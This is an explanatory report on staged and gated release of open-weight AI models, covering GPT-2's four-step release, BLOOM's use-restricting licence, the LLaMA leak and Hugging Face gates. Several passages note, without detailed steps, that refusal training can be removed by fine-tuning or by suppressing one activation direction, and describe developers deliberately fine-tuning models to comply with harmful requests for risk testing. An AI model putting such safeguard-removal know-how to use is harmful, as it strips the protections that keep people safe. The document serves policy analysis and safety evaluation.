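# Staged and gated release of open AI models: how developer communities and governments have set the norms

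## What open release means and why developers do it in stages

Open release is the practice of publishing parts of an AI system for anyone to download. The most important part is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published weights, while other developers keep theirs on private servers and let customers send in requests. Nobody can recall a published file, so some developers widen access in steps, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, and the Chinese company Z.ai did it in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the European Union, the United States, Britain and China and found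 no agreed standard for these practices. It noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would think too dangerous to release.

### The parts of a model

A developer can publish or withhold each piece of a model separately. Inkling, which Mira Murati's American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, can serve as an example. It has 975 billion parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or small fragments, of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

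Inkling's weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Anyone who downloads them can ask the model any question without being monitored, fine-tune it (train it further) on their own material, and share the altered copy. Running or fine-tuning a model of this size requires hardware that few people own.

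To run a model, someone who has the weights also needs the architecture, which is the code that lays out the network, and inference code, which feeds a question through the network and returns an answer. Architecture without weights is an untrained network. Training code records how the developer made the model, and someone with enough data and computing power could use it to make another. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, warned that people can also misuse these replication components.

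If the training data is released, outsiders can see whose writing the model learned from, in which languages, and what private or hazardous material was mixed in. With the training code as well, a well-funded group could retrain the model with some of that data removed. Developers may also release documentation, chiefly a model card (a short statement of what the model is for, how it scored and where it fails) and a technical report. If they publish their evaluation code and test data too, outsiders can rerun the tests to check the scores.

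Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights, so anyone can modify the model, but the company disclosed little about its training data. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the training-data document.

### Open-weight and open source

That gap is why Inkling is an open-weight model but not, in the strict sense, an open-source one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It is based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build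 a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe where it came from and how they selected and filtered it. Inkling's data document would not meet the requirements for data information.

The Linux Foundation's scheme is more detailed. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) thought the word "open" was being used to mean two different things, so *The Model Openness Framework* separates them. Completeness is how many of a model's components the developer published, and openness is whether their licences are permissive. The framework sorts 17 components into three classes. Class III, the entry level, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research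 paper and saved copies of the weights from partway through training. A restrictive licence on the weights disqualifies the whole release, however complete it is.

That last rule affects which models count as fully open. BLOOM is a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, under a licence that forbids certain uses. Solaiman counted it as fully open, White and colleagues call it "source-available", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places it one step short of fully open. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Linux Foundation's framework as a reference standard, but adds that people without the computing power and expertise to run a model may still be unable to use it, even under an open licence.

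### From closed to open, and when, and for whom

Solaiman arranged the options on a six-step scale, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Newer examples fit most of the steps. The examples below for closed, hosted and API access come from Bengio and colleagues. The fully open example is old, but Solaiman considers the model open, and so do White and colleagues.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
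|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Google's Flamingo |
| Gradual or staged | More as time passes | Inkling-Small: a preview first, weights after testing |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own app or site | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
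| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights themselves | Inkling |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and rebuild the model | EleutherAI's GPT-J, with its dataset, the Pile |

The second row, staged release, differs from rows such as hosted access and downloadable weights because it describes a move from one kind of access to another, which could stop at any point in the range. Staging is a decision about when to widen access. Solaiman separately discusses gating, which limits who gets access and which a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access.

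Staging and gating often go together, but they don't have to. A company could open a chatbot to everyone today and publish its weights next month, which would be staging without a gate. In April 2026, Anthropic gated Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, by giving early access to a small group of trusted organisations. Gates work best on hosted models, because the developer can shut an account. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable, though still a barrier, because an approved user can pass the downloaded file to someone else.

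### What the developer gives up

A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which will stop many casual users, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

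*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several controls that a developer permanently gives up by publishing a model's weights. A developer that hosts a model can detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a flaw, decide who may use the model, and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can undo with further training. People sometimes do this unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so it can only publish a new version and hope they switch to it.

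Licences still formally apply after a model is published, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that they do much to restrict its use. They point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, which Meta's terms prohibited. Customers have also overridden safeguards on hosted models through the developers' own fine-tuning services, as Tse and colleagues concede. But the developer of a hosted model can at least see who did it and close the account.

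### What openness is good for

The permanence of open release worries safety researchers, but it also benefits users. As AISI's testers point out, no provider can alter or discontinue a model stored on a user's own machine. A hospital that has tuned a model to draft clinical notes can keep running that exact version for years without sending patients' details to anyone. Bengio and colleagues give adaptation to minority languages as another use. Large developers may never do this work themselves.

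Research also depends on weights, since looking inside a model to see how it arrives at an answer usually requires them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open models with the discovery that refusal training is shallow. Researchers found that they could switch off refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity. This is a problem for developers who publish weights, because anyone who has the weights can do the same. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against what the model does, using the same tools an attacker would, though only if someone takes on that work. Weights alone still leave many questions open, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers who publish them often neglect the documentation.

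Prices suggest that open models may increase competition. In AISI's tests of long simulated cyberattacks, a full-length run at advertised prices cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far than the others. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, thinks openness may help smaller firms learn and catch up, but takes seriously the criticism that large companies open their models to entrench themselves. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among firms that build on models but hardly any among those that supply chips and computing. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies examine the economic benefit directly, and much of the case for it rests on analogy with open-source software.

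### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. This is more useful than asking whether open models are dangerous, because there are strong arguments on both sides of that question. Suppose a model will explain how to grow a harmful bacterium. If a web search explains it equally well, publishing the model adds little risk. If the model also corrects the reader's mistakes at each step and no website does, publishing it adds some risk, and the next step is to find out whether existing defences would stop the reader anyway.

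In October 2023 a group at MIT studied what open models could tell someone who wanted to cause a pandemic, and concluded that governments should prevent the spread of weights. The group made the mistake of not comparing the models with what that person could find on the internet. When RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI made that comparison in separate studies, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with the internet alone.

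Those findings of low marginal risk describe the models of their day, and such findings go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and that these companies added safeguards before release.

It also depends on the baseline. Thinking Machines judged Inkling against open-weight models that anyone could already download. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and then fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, assuming that strangers would do the same. Even these versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company released Inkling. This seems a reasonable way to judge one release, but it can mislead over a series, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.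 If ten releases in a row each add 5 per cent to what an attacker can do, the attacker ends up about 63 per cent more capable, even though no single release looked alarming. Bengio and colleagues raise this worry, and nobody has a settled answer to it.

### What a stage can buy

Delaying a release disadvantages the developer and keeps users from a model they could be using, so it should bring some benefit. One possible benefit is information that might change the decision to release. A developer who offers hosted access first can watch how people try to misuse the model, let outsiders test it, and use what they learn to decide whether to publish the weights.

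For that to work, early testers must be able to do what the public will be able to do later. Typing questions alone gives testers only a lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to tamper with the weights as an attacker would. Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a middle step, in which customers retrain the model on the company's servers while the company can still monitor use and revoke access. Testers also need time, since Solaiman estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The weights must stay private in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

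Above all, the developer has to be willing to stop. If no result could change the publication date, the stages are only a launch schedule. Thinking Machines says access should widen only when the evidence supports it, but it has not yet specified what evidence would be enough or what would make it pause.

Releasing a model in stages can also give defenders time. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. Security researchers already handle ordinary bugs this way, telling the software's maker privately and allowing time for a repair before they tell the public. Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole model when it gave trusted organisations early access.

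For a staged release to help defenders, they must get access to the model, find a problem they can fix, and install the fix before the open release. This works fairly well for software but not for faked intimate images. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of such images and that plausible defences looked hard, so a month's warning gives defenders little they can put in place.

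Rivals also affect how much time defenders have, since that time ends when any developer publishes an equally capable model. AISI's testers found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. These figures cover only cyber tasks, and the testers think their set-up slightly underrates the open models. Delaying a release can give defenders some extra time if the model is ahead of every other open one, but it gives them almost none if the model is behind, because attackers can download a substitute.

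### Norms, laws and who knows what

Most of these practices rest on norms, which are shared expectations that developers follow without being legally required to. A developer who breaks a norm may lose the goodwill of researchers and customers, but doesn't face a regulator or a court as it might for breaking a law. Norms can be set faster than laws, and by the people who do the work. But they constrain only developers who choose to follow them, which is a serious weakness when a single developer can permanently release a dangerous model.

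Governments sometimes ask developers to set norms instead of writing rules themselves. Tse and colleagues report that China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has called on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, including warnings to users about risks and lists of prohibited uses. It makes sense to ask both groups. Developers are likely to understand their own systems best, as Solaiman argues, but one organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to foresee a system's effects on society. The people who adapt and repackage open models see what happens to them after release.

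Bengio and colleagues note that governments have classified intelligence about who is planning an attack and by what means, while AI developers do not. Security agencies may not know what the next models will be able to do. The Centre for Future Generations proposes in *can open weight models ever be safe* that the agencies tell government AI testers which threats to look for and get an early view of new capabilities in return.

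## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries. The results were often coherent but sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would not publish the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. Labs normally published their trained models, so the decision started an argument that lasted most of the year.

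OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of the model's four versions. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no date for releasing the rest. It started calling the process a staged release only in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

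| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

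Early coverage gives the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but these are the same models.

In May, OpenAI listed some of the factors it had weighed before releasing the second version: how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish a copy, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It had also looked for signs of misuse and asked experts about misuse it couldn't observe. The list had no thresholds, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance what result would stop the next release. OpenAI came closest in August, when it wrote in *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version might change the plan for the fourth.

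### What OpenAI learned between releases

Four outside organisations received early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. The main terms appear in OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author later devised the six-step scale of openness. These terms gave OpenAI a lot of control over the researchers checking its work. Partners could use the model only for agreed research and could not pass it on. They had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

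The Cornell study had the clearest effect on the release. In early experiments, a person picked the best of the model's attempts at a news story, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found the chosen stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", and announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

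Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain then ran a larger test in which nobody hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed adverts and other stray text. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest, and the last two did not differ significantly. Some readers suspected fake news, and one noticed that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none suggested that a machine had written it.

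In *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest version. This was marginal-risk reasoning before the term caught on, and its weakness is that the baseline moves with each release. About three quarters of the gain between the 355-million and 1.5-billion versions came with the version OpenAI had already released in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up this survey. If OpenAI had compared the largest version with the one it published in May, the same survey would have shown a significant increase. The survey was also narrow, since it started from a single news story and its respondents were better educated than Americans in general.

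Middlebury's researchers tested whether extremists could adapt the model by fine-tuning copies of it on four collections of writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist). They prompted each copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Each copy soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their positions, although one white supremacist output attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam. A motivated group could therefore make a propaganda generator, but the study did not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone or that extremists lacked propaganda.

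OpenAI also studied how to detect text written by GPT-2. Its May detector looked only at which words and word pairs a text contained. On a test where guessing would score 50 per cent, it was 88 per cent accurate on text from the smallest version but only 74 per cent accurate on text from the largest. The November detector, which used another language model called RoBERTa, was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest version.

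A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time would not be accurate enough for a website to rely on. If one forum post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, then in 10,000 posts it will catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 human-written posts. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. Detection accuracy fell to 76 per cent when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on Amazon reviews. Middlebury found a similar drop in a small test with another lab's detector, but that detector rarely mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account could justify suspicion.

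To look for misuse, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. The staff attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method would miss states and sophisticated criminals. Finding no misuse of a weaker model was some comfort, but it could not reveal much about what people would do with a stronger version that the public didn't have yet.

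### The copies

OpenAI knew from the start that other groups could build their own GPT-2, because it had published the method. It hoped only to limit who would do so first and to gain time for discussion. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that the computing for a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*).

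The first public attempt to replicate the largest GPT-2 came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, using computing power that Google lent him for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on a model of the same size. He announced in June that he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. By then he also knew that it was much worse than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6 (lower is better). In his *Addendum*, he doubted that it could write even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

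Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, counts Leahy's decision among the signs that OpenAI's example was influencing others. She also lists the company Hugging Face, which limited its release of a chatbot, and GROVER, a model like GPT-2 that wrote fake news. GROVER's makers at first held back the large version. These are all real cases of restraint, but Leahy gave up little by withholding a poor copy, even if he thought its faults were easy to fix.

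Others weren't persuaded. In late August, days after the third release, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language models published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019) valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. They reported results similar to the original's on most of the datasets they tried. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

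The Brown copy removed most of the protection that further delay could offer, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could now download one. OpenAI still held back its own for about ten more weeks. In November it acknowledged that others had released even larger models since August. It said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release, which is a reasonable motive but unrelated to keeping GPT-2 away from spammers.

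Even before August, the delay worked best against people who were unlikely to do much damage. Howard thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government trying to swing an election. A government could easily find $100,000, but small organisations that wanted to study or resist such campaigns often could not. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that staging would mainly affect attackers with few or moderate resources.

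### The dispute over withholding the model

Many academics suspected a publicity stunt. Howard reported that researchers in the field were largely hostile, and that some accused OpenAI of keeping the model secret to create hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected in February that journalists had got access to the full model before researchers did, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed. OpenAI had supported its warnings only with a list of possible harms.

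Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need past examples of handling risky research, and that if none existed someone had to create them. His reply doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, and I doubt anything could. Crootof suggests a more useful test, which is whether a developer discloses enough for outsiders to judge a system's abilities and the developer's reasons for secrecy. By that standard, the EFF's complaint was right in February. It was much weaker by November, when OpenAI had published survey results, detection scores and a long account of its reasoning.

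A second group of critics worried that OpenAI would weaken the habit of open publication. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that researchers need the code and weights to check one another's claims and build on them, and that others might follow if OpenAI stopped sharing. He asked OpenAI to at least commit to a release date. The EFF wanted academics to have full access immediately. OpenAI responded with the partnership scheme, which reached four organisations after what its report describes as extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues accept that such agreements were hard to scale up and could disadvantage researchers without much computing power. The Brown students tried several times to reach the model's creators with technical questions, without success.

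Vanya Cohen, one of those students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts from each version, including the ones it was withholding, so outsiders could train detectors without the weights. OpenAI also found in its own tests that RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. But defenders could not learn from the samples what GPT-2 would write after an attacker had fine-tuned it, and detectors did badly on text from fine-tuned models.

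The third objection was that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous enough to withhold. Zhang pointed out that in OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the samples was good enough for direct misuse. He also argued that a technology becomes much less effective for deception once the public knows about it, as happened with Photoshop. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

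Cornell's results partly contradict Zhang, since readers were more forgiving of nonsense than he was. Many who noticed mistakes in a story explained them away. But a successful disinformation campaign takes much more than fooling a reader, and nobody found one that used GPT-2. Clark later took a similar view of his own forecast. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective in which he compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

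### What the delay achieved

The staged release produced useful information. OpenAI had little evidence in February beyond its own impressions, and by November it knew roughly how convincing each version was, how well detectors worked and how easily others could copy the model. But I can't find a point where this evidence changed the outcome. OpenAI released each larger version despite worrying findings about credibility and extremist fine-tuning. That may have been correct, given how little misuse turned up, but it is hard to tell because OpenAI set no thresholds beforehand.

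The defenders gained less. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did test for bias and found, for example, that GPT-2 tended to portray criminals as male. Preparing for misuse was harder. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for how they handle software bugs. The EFF replied that fake news has no maker to notify and no repair to wait for, so no particular length of delay would make the release safe. I think this was the best objection. The detectors developed in those nine months were useful for research but didn't solve the problem. Four years later, Solaiman still found no standard interval between stages.

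Inkling has 650 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying he had trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. The survey scores and detection rates for GPT-2 don't indicate how current systems would perform. Later developers could still reuse the release procedure, which was to publish a smaller version first, give outsiders supervised access to the larger ones, look for misuse and copies, and explain each step in public.

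OpenAI chose the partners, set the terms and decided when to release each version, and no government had a formal role. In its February announcement, OpenAI urged governments to monitor AI's effects and abilities more systematically. Its staff testified to Congress in June and consulted defence and intelligence policymakers, and several governments experimented with GPT-2 themselves.

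## BLOOM and LLaMA: a restrictive licence and an application form

OpenAI limited GPT-2 by keeping the larger versions private for up to nine months. Two later developers each released a whole model at once, and tried to restrict either how people used it or who could get it. In July 2022 BigScience, a group of volunteer researchers, let anyone download its multilingual model BLOOM under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use. In February 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but within days anyone could get the weights through file-sharing.

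### A public supercomputer and a thousand volunteers

BigScience began in early 2021 with talks between Hugging Face and the two public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay: GENCI, which provides computing for French research, and IDRIS, which runs the machine. According to BigScience's *Short history*, French academics and companies soon joined, and the group applied in February for 5 million hours of computing time. Once it had more than 200 members, it organised itself as a year-long research workshop.

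The volunteers wanted to build a large language model in public because few people outside wealthy companies could study one. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds of them worked directly on something the project released. The volunteers included computer scientists, linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists. They split into 30 working groups, and members could join several.

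BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took three and a half months on 384 chips, a total of 1,082,990 hours of computation according to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022). ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* values the grant at $3 million.

The French state therefore paid for most of what made BLOOM possible, but the volunteers wrote the terms of release. Two BigScience working groups decide on the licence, one for legal and ethical questions and one for governing the model, according to the *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, which promotes "responsible AI licences" like BLOOM's.

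### What BLOOM's users may not do

The volunteers first agreed on an ethical charter, which listed values such as openness, diversity and responsibility. The charter was not legally enforceable, so they turned parts of it into a licence. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drafters also used the model card to learn what BLOOM was likely to do badly. BigScience had released its code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but wrote different terms for the model.

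Some of the 13 forbidden uses would be wrong with any tool, such as exploiting children, harassing or impersonating people, and spreading provable falsehoods to hurt someone. Other bans reflect the model's weaknesses. Even with good intentions, nobody may use BLOOM to give medical advice, interpret medical test results, make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or help police or immigration officials predict who will commit fraud.

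Anyone who publishes text from BLOOM must also disclose that a machine wrote it. A researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, complained about this rule in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience opened on Hugging Face. The researcher pointed out that the rule affected the entire field, since a hidden message is of little use in text labelled as machine-written.

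The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a later version of the licence for any model, advises people whose use is harmless but forbidden to ask the licensor for permission. This is practical when the licensor is a company with a legal department, but BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a temporary workshop of volunteers.

The restrictions are meant to bind everyone who receives the model, even in modified form. A firm that fine-tunes BLOOM and sells the result can set its own price and most of its own terms, but it must put BLOOM's use restrictions into its contract with each customer and supply a copy of the original licence. A customer who adapts the model again and passes it on must do the same. These duties also apply to a firm that only offers hosted access, and to anyone who trains a new model on BLOOM's output so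 that it performs similarly. They don't apply to BigScience's code.

The GPL, a well-known software licence, lets people modify a program but requires any modified versions they distribute to carry the same terms. BigScience used this technique to apply its list of prohibitions to modified versions of BLOOM.

### StarCoder and the spread of the licence

Many people asked whether they could redistribute BLOOM. They could, but the word "responsible" in the licence's name hadn't made that clear, and Meta had released an earlier language model, OPT, under a similar-looking licence that allowed only research. The drafters of BLOOM's licence therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licences that allow free use and redistribution subject to behavioural restrictions. Within months, Stability AI adapted BLOOM's licence for its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

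BigCode, a sister project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, used another version of the licence in 2023 for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. BigCode added a requirement that anyone who shares StarCoder keep its model card, and that anyone who shares a modified version describe the changes in a card at least as good as the original. This rule is easier to police than a ban on harassment because anyone can check a model's page for the card.

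In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) counted the licences on Hugging Face in May 2025. The site held 1.7 million models, and almost 650,000 of them had a licence. Of the licensed models, 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences and about 12 per cent carried use restrictions. The restricted models numbered roughly 79,000, or under 5 per cent of all models on the site.

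The same group had earlier found that the restricted share grew from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. The share appears to have since fallen by almost half, although McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as still growing, which may be true of the number of models. The count overstates how many developers chose restrictions, since anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion or BLOOM has to keep them.

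An online tool that let people assemble their own licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses provides better evidence that developers wanted such terms. People created 308 licences with it in 14 months, although it was little advertised. The most popular type allowed only research use. Clauses against deception were among the most often chosen, but few people selected those about warfare or bodily harm.

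PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, has said it prefers very open models whose licences prohibit unethical use.

### LLaMA's application form

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and promised to consider each one individually. Those it approved could use LLaMA only for non-commercial research. Requests went through Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

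Within days the weights were on the anonymous forum 4chan and on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta therefore could not undo the leak by getting one website to delete the file. People who got LLaMA this way hadn't filled in the application form or agreed to any terms.

In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whom it had consulted about the risk. They also asked whether Meta had tracked misuse since the leak, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to publish. The last question was probably the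 most useful, because it applied to Meta's next model as well as to the one that had leaked.

The senators accepted that open models help research and competition. They complained that Meta should have expected the leak and had published hardly any assessment of the consequences. The criticism of Meta's assessment was well founded, since its documents covered little beyond technical measurements of bias. The senators' evidence of harm was weaker. They showed that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they cited were automated chats on the dating app Tinder and the Stanford chatbot Alpaca, which its makers took offline after it gave wrong answers.

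The letter did not persuade Meta to restrict access further. That same month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported plans for a version that businesses could use, which Meta released in July as Llama 2. Meta stopped selecting applicants by profession and relied instead on a licence that listed prohibited uses, much like BigScience's.

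Meta's licence also protected its business. Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) notes that nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models, and that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta. Neither term helps to stop harassment or fraud. A developer that limits use by large companies can also lose the exemption that European Union law gives to open-source models. Meta changed some of its terms in later versions.

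| Version | Who could have it | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use allowed; prohibited uses; no improving other language models; special licence for the largest companies |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Improving other models allowed, if their names begin with "Llama" |
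| Llama 4, April 2025 | As before, but not people or companies based in the EU | Similar prohibited uses |

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets any developer put a gate on a model. Visitors can then read the model's description but cannot download its files. To request access, they must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for details such as the applicant's employer, country and intended use, and can require the applicant to accept a licence. Meta asked Llama 3 applicants for their name, date of birth, country and affiliation.

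Hugging Face can then approve every request automatically, or the developer can review each one by hand. Automatic approval keeps nobody out, but it gives the developer a list of people who have accepted the terms. Manual approval lets the developer choose who gets access, if someone has time to check the answers. Each approval covers one account, so colleagues at the same university each have to apply.

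The files an approved user downloads work without further contact with Hugging Face, so withdrawing approval only stops new downloads. Llama 2's licence allowed users to redistribute the files as long as they passed on the terms too, and some soon posted copies on Hugging Face without a gate.

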